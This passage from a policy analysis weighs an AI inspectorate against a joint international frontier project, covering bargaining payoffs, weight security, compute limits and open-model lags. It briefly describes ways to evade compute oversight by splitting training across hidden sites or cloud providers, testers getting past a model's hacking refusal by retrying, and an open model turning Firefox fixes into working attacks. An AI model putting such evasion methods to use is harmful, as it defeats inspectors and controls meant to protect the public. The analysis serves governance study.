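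If the United States and China are nearly level in AI, an oversight-first plan should therefore give inspectors limits to enforce from the start, rather than begin with transparency alone. Otherwise, both countries might speed up once the first inspection report shows how close they are.

Followers may be more reckless than leaders, as the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests. But in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile follower avoids a risky technology unless it catches up, so the danger comes mainly from followers that are both capable and very hostile. The follower in the example above loses 1 point under oversight. If it is likely to gamble on risky technology, the leader would be foolish to withhold the side payment.

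### When a pause serves both sides

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give two countries a simpler choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far apart the countries are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be. The last can exceed the value of winning. Roussel and colleagues find four kinds of outcome. The final column adds what each implies for a negotiator:

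| Outcome | What the countries do | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause, because racing looks suicidal | Very little |
| Trust | Both would pause if they were sure the other would | Verification |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Verification, plus a reward for the follower |
| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect it to end badly | A smaller advantage for the winner |

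The case for starting with oversight is strongest when fear of cheating is the only obstacle to joining. If a country would keep racing even if it knew its rival had stopped, inspectors alone would achieve nothing. A joint project could help in that situation by sharing the benefits, which reduces the advantage of winning.

Preemption is most likely when the countries are almost level, even though equal rivals reach a deal easily in the payoff example. If each expects 50 points, racing is worth 40 to each, while oversight gives both 42 without any side payment. Both would also accept a joint project that gives the leader a 52% share. These findings can both be right, because a close rival gains from an agreement that everyone keeps but gains even more from secretly breaking it. Verification is therefore most valuable when the two sides are close.

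Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is limited but growing, because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, but presidents and generals may see the risk differently. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause.

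### Keeping the follower in

For a side payment from the leader to work, the follower has to believe that it will continue. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the follower can no longer threaten to restart the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the leader instead makes a single large payment in advance, the follower could take the money and race anyway.

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study a different bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The follower keeps learning, so it could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and follower is moderate, because a leader very far ahead doesn't need a deal and a follower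 very close behind would rather try to win.

This arrangement resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries civilian nuclear technology in return for not building weapons. The arrangement does not require a joint laboratory, and it may not require perfect inspections. But it means giving a rival useful technology, which would be hard for Washington after years of restricting chip sales to China.

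Young relies on repeated dealings to keep members from cheating. Suppose a member gains *C* each period by cooperating, or *D* once by cheating and then *P* in every later period as punishment. Cooperation lasts if δ, the value the member places on the next period relative to this one, is at least (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*). If *C* is 6, *D* is 10 and *P* is 2, δ must be at least 0.5. Young also requires affordable verification and credible punishments. Members that cheat would lose access to the consortium's models within 72 hours.

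The promise of future cooperation could work well to deter small violations. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that one successful violation might make the cheater too powerful to punish later. If that is a real possibility, members can't rely on that promise alone and need inspectors to detect cheating before it succeeds.

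### The leading state

The United States would lose most by sharing, so it needs the largest incentive. MacAskill suggests several in the Forethought paper that sets out his plan. Other countries would share the cost of the project and contribute researchers who might not want to help America dominate the world. American researchers might also be more willing to work for an international project than for a purely national one. Chip suppliers could supply the project first, expand their factories and refuse to sell to countries that broke the rules.

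MacAskill also notes that allies could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, sell them to China instead, close their markets to American AI, or start their own project. In the example above, a threat that cut the leader's expected share from 80 points to 60 would make a 52% offer acceptable. But the Netherlands would hurt its most valuable company by withholding chip machines, and it depends on American protection. MacAskill agrees that many of these threats look unlikely today. He thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed superintelligence was close, and that threats would not need to be as credible if the demands were mild.

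Oversight requires Americans to give up less ownership than joint development does, but more secrecy. A government can let inspectors count its missiles without making them less destructive, whereas a cyberweapon may become useless once a rival knows about it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Countries that signed the ban on biological weapons had nuclear weapons to rely on, or allies that did. That treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. The United States accepted treaty limits on missile defences when the defences didn't work very well, and withdrew when they began to look useful.

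That record is a serious problem for the oversight-first view, but the record for joint projects is no better. The most similar plan for a powerful weapon, in 1946, failed. Major powers have been more willing to stop others from acquiring a technology they already have themselves. The same paper concludes that a non-proliferation agreement may have to come before anything more ambitious, because it preserves the leaders' position. However, such an agreement would not slow the race between the United States and China.

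An exclusive mandate would at least make inspection simpler. If that cut the loss from inspection in the example from 3 points to 1 for a joint project, the leader would still need 68.4% to join, far more than 52%.

### A rival close behind

Whether China would join depends on which joint project it is offered. MacAskill would not make China a founder, because he assumes Washington would refuse. Under his plan, China would give up its independent programme for a minority stake in an organisation its main rival could usually control. It might still accept if the alternative were complete exclusion from advanced AI, but its own chip industry weakens that threat.

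Goldstein and Salib's American-Chinese laboratory would be much more attractive to Beijing but less attractive to Washington. Under the original numbers, an equal split would give each country 47.5 points. The follower would almost triple its payoff, but the leader would refuse unless the risk of racing exceeded about 41%.

Under international oversight, China would keep its companies and could learn whether the United States was about to pull ahead, but it would have to reveal its own weaknesses. If the agreed limit applied equally to both countries, it would also stop the United States from extending its lead, which would be good for China and bad for the United States. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager warn that such a limit might intensify the race by keeping several competitors close to it, each within reach of winning. A limit with weak inspections could therefore be worse than no limit.

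### Countries further back

Most countries have no frontier programme to give up, so benefits such as the cheap model access in MacAskill's plan can persuade them more easily. An inspectorate could offer chips or access to markets. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose that members certify a country's AI rules and restrict exports of specialised hardware to uncertified countries. They would also make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a member could not supply outsiders and stay certified.

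This could attract members quickly once a few large markets joined, but it would do little if the United States stayed out and offered the same chips bilaterally. Smaller countries would then choose between an international certificate and a direct deal with the country that has most of the chips.

A joint project might also give many governments only second-class membership. In Young's illustrative consortium, full members would need perhaps 20% of the compute of today's leading laboratories and models that reached 80% of the best benchmark performance. A country that met only one condition would get delayed access and limited votes, and one that met neither would be an observer. Many would remain observers for a long time. An inspectorate with one vote per country would look fairer to them, but its rules would matter less if the leaders in AI ignored it.

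Including everyone at the start would be slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compare two rounds of trade talks in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues also describe a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators left many legal obligations out of the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

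This favours starting either institution with a small group. A joint project can easily start this way, because its members benefit even if outsiders stay away. An inspectorate that covers only cooperative countries benefits its members less, since the secret programmes they worry about may be elsewhere.

### Companies

Companies have reasons to prefer oversight to a joint project, which would replace their control of their best models with a contract or shares. That could suit a cloud provider that mainly wants customers, but a company whose whole value lies in owning a leading model would give up much more.

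Common standards would let each company keep its products while its competitors took on the same burdens. That is consistent with the leading companies publicly supporting oversight but not a merger, though their support commits them to little while no government is offering a binding agreement.

Companies may be easier to inspect than armies, because a government can use an outside inspector to reassure other countries that its companies are obeying the rules. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager expected governments to take a much larger role in AI, and warned against building a system that assumed otherwise. The American export order of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, suggests that they were right. Even if a company supported an inspectorate, its government could refuse to let the inspectors in.

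### What governments have done so far

The United States has been more hostile to international bodies than the payoff example would lead one to expect. In February 2025 it refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. The panel could write reports but had no power to inspect anyone, so the burden of inspections cannot explain that vote. The administration objects to international authority over AI in principle, and a better share of a joint project might not change its mind.

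The US government offers benefits to friendly countries through its own deals. In July 2025 it announced a programme to export packages of American chips, models and software to allies. This gives countries that are behind in AI some of what an international organisation would offer, but without a vote.

China has taken nearly the opposite approach. Also in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and China published an action plan that emphasised the UN, shared infrastructure and help for developing countries. These offers make sense for a country that is behind the leader and wants support from others. They also require China to give up little. The plan did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres or propose a joint frontier laboratory, so it is weak evidence that China would accept either institution in a form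 that restrained it.

The U.S. and Chinese governments have cooperated when they had to give up little. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that the two countries still cooperate to some extent on AI development. The incident hotline the governments agreed on in September 2026 doesn't require either side to admit inspectors or share models. Either can stop answering it without losing anything, which is probably why both agreed so easily.

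## Which order spreads dangerous capability further

The models, chips and technical knowledge that would persuade countries to take part in a joint project could also make dangerous AI more common. An oversight body has less to share, but it leaves several companies building frontier models and does not automatically stop any of them from publishing the weights. How far capability spreads probably depends more on whether an agreement limits what everyone else may train and release than on which institution comes first. A joint project that neither merges nor limits existing developers would make the problem slightly worse by adding another developer.

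Capability can spread as weights or as know-how. Someone who copies a model's weights may not be able to build the next model, while someone who learns how the developer trained it can, with enough chips and time, go on to improve it. Better protection for weights limits only the first kind of spread.

### What a joint project would share

An international project has more participants than a purely American one, which could make its secrets harder to keep. In the Forethought paper, MacAskill lists this as a drawback of his own plan. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, so several governments would control the buildings, power supplies and network connections that the world's most advanced models rely on.

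Much of the know-how for building frontier models is in people's heads. The notes to *Article IX* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, the draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cite David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory. He estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. If he was even roughly right, a joint laboratory that trained 20 engineers from each of nine founding countries could double that number, and many of the new engineers would eventually go home. MacAskill's version would add fewer people, because it would hire an existing company whose staff already know the methods.

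The project must also decide whether members receive the model's weights or only access to the model. MacAskill's draft treaty lets members buy advanced chips but gives them no copies of the model. Goldstein and Salib's American-Chinese laboratory would give each country its own version. A government that fears being cut off would find this much more attractive. But every copy is another target for thieves, and whoever holds one can remove its safeguards. The project could not take a copy back, just as Canada could not recover the reactor it supplied to India during Atoms for Peace.

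Access to a model is easier to withdraw than its weights, which limits the spread of dangerous capability but makes members less secure. After the American export order of June 2026, many governments will probably ask for the weights.

### What separate developers leave exposed

If several companies keep building frontier models, thieves can target the least secure one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single joint project could have a 40% chance of losing its weights, four times that of any one company, and a theft would still be slightly less likely than with five companies. But the joint project would probably have the best model, so a theft from it would spread more capability than a theft from one company.

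An oversight body could require every company to improve its security, but the companies may not be able to do enough alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Each company would then need its own secure buildings and vetted staff.

Oversight can also spread secrets, because inspectors learn them. Inspectors who only count chips learn little about how to build a model, but some plans would let them learn much more. Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It treaty requires developers to give the agency all their training code before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These runs are small by current standards, but some of the methods would also work in larger ones. Inspectors might also interview researchers and work inside high-risk organisations. The treaty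 would keep as much of what they learned confidential as possible. Even so, an inspector who had seen several developers' code might know things the developers didn't know about each other, and would be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service.

Dangerous capability can spread without theft when a developer publishes a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that anyone can then copy the weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the institute's testers got around the refusal by trying a few more times. An oversight body could forbid the release of models above some level of capability without founding a laboratory, whereas a joint project could do so only if its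 treaty also bound developers outside the project.

### Which protections exist

Companies already sell access to closed models without handing over the weights. Protecting the computers that run the model from a hostile government is harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities that would divide their systems into isolated parts, use devices that let data flow in only one direction, and use mathematical methods to check that the design is secure. RAND concludes that proven technologies are enough to build them today, but proven components don't guarantee that a complete facility would withstand years of attack. In 2026, IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the government prototype security guidelines against weight theft in one of its own facilities.

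These facilities are for running finished models, but a joint project would also have to protect models during training, when researchers need to change them. Customers can also train their own models on a model's answers without seeing its weights, a technique called distillation. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A government with only limited access to a frontier model would probably gain much less, but the project would still need to watch for distillation.

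MacAskill would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, "if technically feasible". Cryptographers can split a key into nine parts so that any six can reconstruct it and any five reveal nothing. This works well for a stored file, but AI chips ordinarily calculate with unencrypted numbers, so the founders would have to decrypt the model before anyone could use it or train it further. If the American government then seized a running data centre, it would find the weights in memory unless secure hardware protected them or another founder used a shut-off switch in time. No group of governments has shared a frontier model this way.

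Compartmented research, in which people see only what they need for their own task, has a much longer record in weapons programmes. Hausenloy and colleagues want it for MAGIC because it protects methods as well as weights. But people working on safety may need to see the whole system to notice a problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time for these warnings from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel could carry a warning to the project's leaders without opening every compartment, but someone would still have to notice the danger first.

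### Training across several countries

Distributed training would help a joint project pool compute, but it would also make a secret project easier to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates data centres in different places, while in decentralised training, many people or companies contribute chips without a central coordinator.

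Both usually give each site its own copy of the model and part of the data. The sites train separately and then combine their changes. Combining after every step requires extremely fast connections, but newer methods let each site take up to 500 steps before combining, with only a small loss in performance. OpenAI and Google have already trained leading models, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, across more than one data centre, but neither has said how far apart the sites were.

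#### What Europe would gain

The bridge powers' plan to pool compute depends partly on these methods. The RAND study *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) finds that distributed training would substantially ease two of Europe's three bottlenecks. Power companies are usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than a single enormous one, and the applications can go through different national queues at the same time. Governments would also cooperate more easily if more of them could host part of the project.

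Chips are the remaining bottleneck. Distributed training would let Europe combine clusters that are individually too small for frontier work, but would not add chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. If Europe builds everything confirmed or likely, it will have about 3.2 million by 2030, but the United States will have at least 19.4 million. Europe would therefore go from about 9% of the American total to at most 16%.

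The ratio is probably more reliable than the totals. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts one data centre in Memphis at 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November, more than the study's figure for the whole United States ten months earlier. The study may count only data centres that researchers have identified.

Europe would also lose some performance by dividing its chips. Using one of the leading methods to spread a training run across eight groups of chips has the same effect as cutting its compute by a third, so 123,000 chips would perform like about 82,000 in one place. Fast fibre connections could reduce the loss. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge the more basic limit that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models.

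#### What inspectors would lose

A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days, but satellites might spot it. A government could instead put 1,000 chips in each of ten buildings that looked ordinary from above. If splitting up the chips cut performance by about a third, the run would take about 14 months. The government would also need to keep ten sites secret, with more staff who might talk.

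Companies could use the same trick to avoid a compute limit by dividing one training run among several cloud providers, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". The providers might recognise the pattern of traffic between sites, but they would find this difficult unless they shared information. In one experiment, INTELLECT-1, computers on different continents trained a model together and combined their work only once every 38 minutes. A company could vary the timing to make the pattern harder to find. Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to work, because distributed training lets the chips be in different places but doesn't reduce the number needed.

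Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

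But they could break a strict limit long before reaching the frontier. By the end of 2025, the largest runs had used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of what MAGIC or MIRI's draft would allow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once gathered enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, 20 times the limit. An AI project would probably use the same machines less efficiently, but enforcing a low limit would still require more than finding large data centres.

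#### MIRI's proposed restrictions

*Article VIII* of the If Anyone Builds It treaty would restrict research into distributed and decentralised training and into methods designed for ordinary consumer hardware. The agency would classify this research as Controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or Banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its separate draft agreement explains that limiting large runs is not enough because better algorithms and hardware gradually make it easier to train a dangerous model. Under that draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods.

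Andersson Lipcsey and Negele want Europe to prepare its power grids, fibre network and regulations for distributed training. If bridge powers founded their partnership first, they would be funding research that MIRI wants to restrict and would have a strong reason to oppose the restriction later. If the restriction came first, they might lose their best way to pool compute.

The restriction comes rather late, since researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere have already published many of the methods, but it could still slow improvements to them. A treaty might allow distributed training between declared data centres and ban methods for hiding it among small ones, but both rely on the same technical advances. Inspectors would probably have to judge individual projects, which requires much more expertise than counting chips.

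### How quickly a compute limit loses force

Even a well-enforced limit on compute becomes less effective as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year. The 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and the writer admits that the evidence is poor. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate of about sixtyfold, though the median across the capability levels it examines is sixteenfold.

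Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer can train a model with that ability under a limit of *L* after log(10²⁷/*L*) ÷ log(*r*) years. Epoch AI's estimates give these results:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time before it fits under 10²⁶ FLOP | Time before it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 10 years |
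| Tenfold | 1 year | 3 years |
| Fiftyfold | 7 months | 21 months |

At the tenfold yearly rate, a secret project with a hundredth of the joint project's compute would be only two years behind. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 10²⁴ within three years to keep pace.

Training would also become affordable to more groups. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If the compute needed also fell tenfold each year, the chip cost of training a model with a given ability would fall about fifteenfold a year. A run that cost $1 billion today would cost about $67 million next year and $4.5 million the year after, before staff and other expenses.

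A limit might last longer than these calculations suggest. Much of the measured progress may come from better data, including text that stronger models produced. A joint project that restricted access to its models could make this source of progress less useful to outsiders, although some studies that tried to exclude it still found rapid progress. Some improvements also work better in larger training runs. In one experiment, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind current language models, made training 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer trying to stay under a limit might therefore gain less from new methods than the leading laboratories do.

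A joint project could stay ahead even as others matched its earlier abilities, because it would have more compute than anyone else and could use the same improved methods. But a lead only partly protects against threats like an AI model that helps people make biological weapons. Once small groups can train such a model themselves, the project's better model helps mainly if governments have used the extra time from its lead to prepare defences.

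### How far behind open models are

Openly released models make frontier abilities available to people who cannot train a model themselves, and in late 2026 the delay is roughly three to seven months on most recent comparisons. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the hacking ability of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier.

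It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But the newer Barry estimate is near the top of that range. On general capability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it reported in October 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from six months before in overall ability and one from four months before in hacking.

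Open models may be further behind closed ones than public test scores suggest. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for public tests. The comparisons also leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

A model can cause harm without being at the frontier. Firefox's developers publish some security fixes before users receive the update, and the fixes can reveal the flaws they repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. People can also keep improving an open model after its release. Kryś and colleagues note that this later training is particularly well suited to running on computers in different places,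 so a ban on large new training runs would not stop it.

Merging only Western developers would leave Chinese companies free to publish their models. Even a worldwide exclusive mandate could not recall models already in circulation. If current gaps between closed and open models persist, governments would have about three to seven months after a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model to prevent the release of an open model with the same ability. Founding a joint project would almost certainly take longer. Governments could ban such releases sooner, and a public release is much easier to detect than a secret training run, but the ban would need China's support to work.

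Governments could also limit everyone else's training before starting a joint project. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's rate implies, a limit set at a thousandth of the compute that a dangerous ability first required would keep that ability out of reach for about three years. If governments imposed the limit at the start and then spent two years negotiating a joint project, about a year of that protection would remain when the project opened.

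## How each order shifts bargaining power

Two years of talks about a joint project would change what each country could demand from it. The first institution to be set up also affects the next one's terms. Its founders write the voting rules, host the facilities and gain the know-how, while countries that join later have to negotiate from outside. A country that has already sent its engineers and chips to a joint project has less to withhold if its partners change the terms.

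MacAskill's plan for an American-led project, published by Forethought, shows how much founding status could be worth. The nine founders would hold 67% of the equity, just enough for a two-thirds vote. Even if China bought the entire 23% on sale and every country with a share of the reserved 10% voted with it, they could not block a major decision that all the founders supported. Only founders would hold the shut-off switches and the pieces of the encrypted model. Under the draft treaty, a two-thirds vote could exclude even a country willing to invest and obey the rules.

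Rules like these are hard to change later. Cihon and colleagues note that international institutions often fail to adapt, citing the International Labour Organization's struggle in the 1990s to reform how members take part and make rules. They also warn that an institution that neither works nor collapses can block a better one. This could happen with an inspectorate as easily as with a joint project. Intelsat's members did renegotiate its voting rules, but only after the United States had made the choices it cared about most.

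### What waiting costs

In the payoff example, a leader that expects 80 of the 100 points from a race needs at least 67.4% of a joint project. If the leader pulls further ahead while talks continue, it might come to expect 95 points from a race. With the same 20% risk of catastrophe, racing would then be worth 0.8 × 95 = 76 points to the leader. The joint project would still be worth 95 points in total, so the leader's minimum share would rise to 76/95, or 80%. Racing would be worth only 4 points to the follower, down from 16, so the follower would accept a much smaller share.

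| Points the leader expects from the race | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Follower's share if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 41.6% |
| 80 | 67.4% | 16.8% | 24.7% |
| 95 | 80.0% | 4.2% | 12.1% |

In this example, delay halves what the follower gets but doesn't make a deal less likely, because cooperation adds 15 points to the total in every row.

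If the follower is catching up, delay strengthens its bargaining position, so the leader should seek an agreement early. Intelsat's European members were catching up and could wait without losing bargaining power, but countries behind the United States in AI probably can't.

But a leader that foresees the rise to 95 points will ask for 80% immediately. Early talks therefore help followers most when the leader is unsure how its lead will develop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this idea to the United States and China. Before anyone knows who will win, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share.

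### Promises the leader may not keep

An early deal also has to survive any later change in power, and a deal more generous to followers needs stronger enforcement. If the two countries divide the gain equally at the start, the leader gets 71.5 points. If racing later becomes worth 76 points to the leader, it could gain 4.5 by leaving, so the penalty for leaving would have to be larger than that. If the leader instead gets MacAskill's 52% share, worth 49.4 points, the penalty would have to exceed 26.6.

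A joint project that ended the race would stop the leader from pulling ahead in the usual way. But joining could still put the leader further ahead, as delay would, if the follower moved its best engineers and chips to the leader's territory. If the project later split, the leader might keep many of them, and the follower would have to rebuild its own programme.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a harder version of this problem, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that AI could make the United States so much stronger that penalties which look severe today would no longer matter. If AI caused very rapid economic growth, for example, even an enormous fine might become trivial. Another difficulty is that a sincere promise may not survive a change of president or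 the temptation of overwhelming power.

Public promises are a weak remedy because they rely on somebody to punish a government that breaks them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. A promise to allies might be somewhat safer, since more Americans would object to breaking it, but the allies could do little if they had become much weaker. The alternative is to make abuse very difficult or impossible, not just to discourage it. Dividing the keys to a model among several governments is an attempt to do this.

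If nobody is sure that AI will give one country a decisive advantage, partial reassurance may be enough to stop an adversary from attacking first. Allies deciding whether to join a project would have similar doubts, but they should want more than partial reassurance because they would be giving up their own frontier development.

### An American project and its Chinese rival

An American-led project would give allies a few vetoes, but they would help build an organisation that the United States mostly controls, and the alternatives could shrink as it grew. If chip makers eventually sold their best chips only to the project, a country that joined late would have nowhere else to buy them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* leaves open what bargaining power poorer countries would have, which is a large gap because most latecomers would be poorer countries.

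China could avoid negotiating as a latecomer by founding its own organisation, which it has already started to do. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more joined soon afterwards. A council of members will make WAICO's decisions, but the organisation was still settling its leadership.

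WAICO's priorities are training, practical cooperation and support for the UN's work on AI. It is neither a joint frontier project nor an oversight body, but its members already have a council and a headquarters in China that they could use if they later want either. This gives Beijing some of a founder's advantages.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined. In August 2026, the State Department drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and China's group. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, quotes the letter as saying "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". According to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), countries that also joined China's group would lose their place in the American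 one. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, had joined both.

Pax Silica is not binding, so a country that leaves it loses little except goodwill and shared investment opportunities. A country would lose much more by leaving a joint project that supplied it with models and chips. Such a project would make it harder for countries like Kazakhstan to deal with both groups, though it would not create the division between them.

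A simulation produced similar results, although AI agents playing governments and companies are weak evidence of what real ones would do. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), agents in a case about the semiconductor dispute formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese partners. When the rules required each agent to include a rival, about half of the coalitions included both. Those mixed coalitions made deals that covered older chips and safety cooperation but left out the most advanced technology.

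### What oversight freezes

Oversight leaves companies, chips and know-how where they are. Countries with leading developers can keep selling their existing models, while countries without such developers may give up the chance to build their own. A treaty that offers the second group nothing in return mostly preserves the current ranking of countries in AI.

Putting oversight first can also give the leading countries control of the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with the United States and China as the only members of its executive council. Other countries might join the council if they had significant power or "specific leverage" over AI development. The drafters want few decision-makers so that the agreement can change quickly. That is a good reason, but most members would be bound by limits set by two rivals.

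The drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under their agreement, because it would stand still while other countries could catch up to the limit. Whether such a limit benefits a follower depends on what would happen without one. In the payoff example, the follower loses 1 point under oversight if its position would otherwise have stayed the same. If it would otherwise have fallen to an expected share of 5, it gains 11 points, because it gets 15 instead of 4.

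A country that is falling behind should want a limit early, even if the limit looks unfair. The leader would get 69 points under that limit instead of the 76 it could expect by pulling ahead, so it would refuse unless it received at least 7 points in compensation.

Under oversight, followers keep their engineers and chips at home, so they can leave and resume development if the leader breaks its promises. A joint project may not give them this protection. It weakens if the leader keeps learning from its existing models while everyone else's researchers move to other work. Followers should therefore insist on benefits such as chips or model access in the same treaty as the inspections. If the treaty only promises later talks about benefits, followers will have given up their easiest way to demand those benefits.

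Delay might get followers better terms in a less effective treaty. The drafters expect verification to become harder as chips spread and supply chains become less concentrated. More countries would then have something to offer or withhold.

### A model, a machine or a market

The bridge powers' joint project is partly an attempt to gain leverage before others write the rules. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it would make its members "rule-makers" in AI governance even if it didn't lead the frontier. A usable model would make it easier for members to refuse bad terms.

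But a second-best model doesn't take anything away from the United States, so it helps its owners reject an offer more than it helps them get a better one. The model also loses value as the frontier moves, so members have to keep paying for new versions. EFAI, the European laboratory, plans to publish openly, which leaves it little to withhold.

#### The limits of ASML

Chip-making equipment looks like a stronger source of bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chip makers use to produce the most advanced chips. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (December 2026), Boekestijn proposed cutting off American buyers unless Europe got access to advanced American models, and talking to China if that failed. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*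 similarly argues that the United States doesn't control the most important source of leverage in the contest over chips.

The best evidence on whether this leverage works is discouraging. From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an older type of machine to China. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both governments to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch any influence.

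Washington restricted its own equipment makers before asking the Dutch to act, a step one American official called a "down payment". ASML kept shipping machines for months after the two governments reached a deal. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

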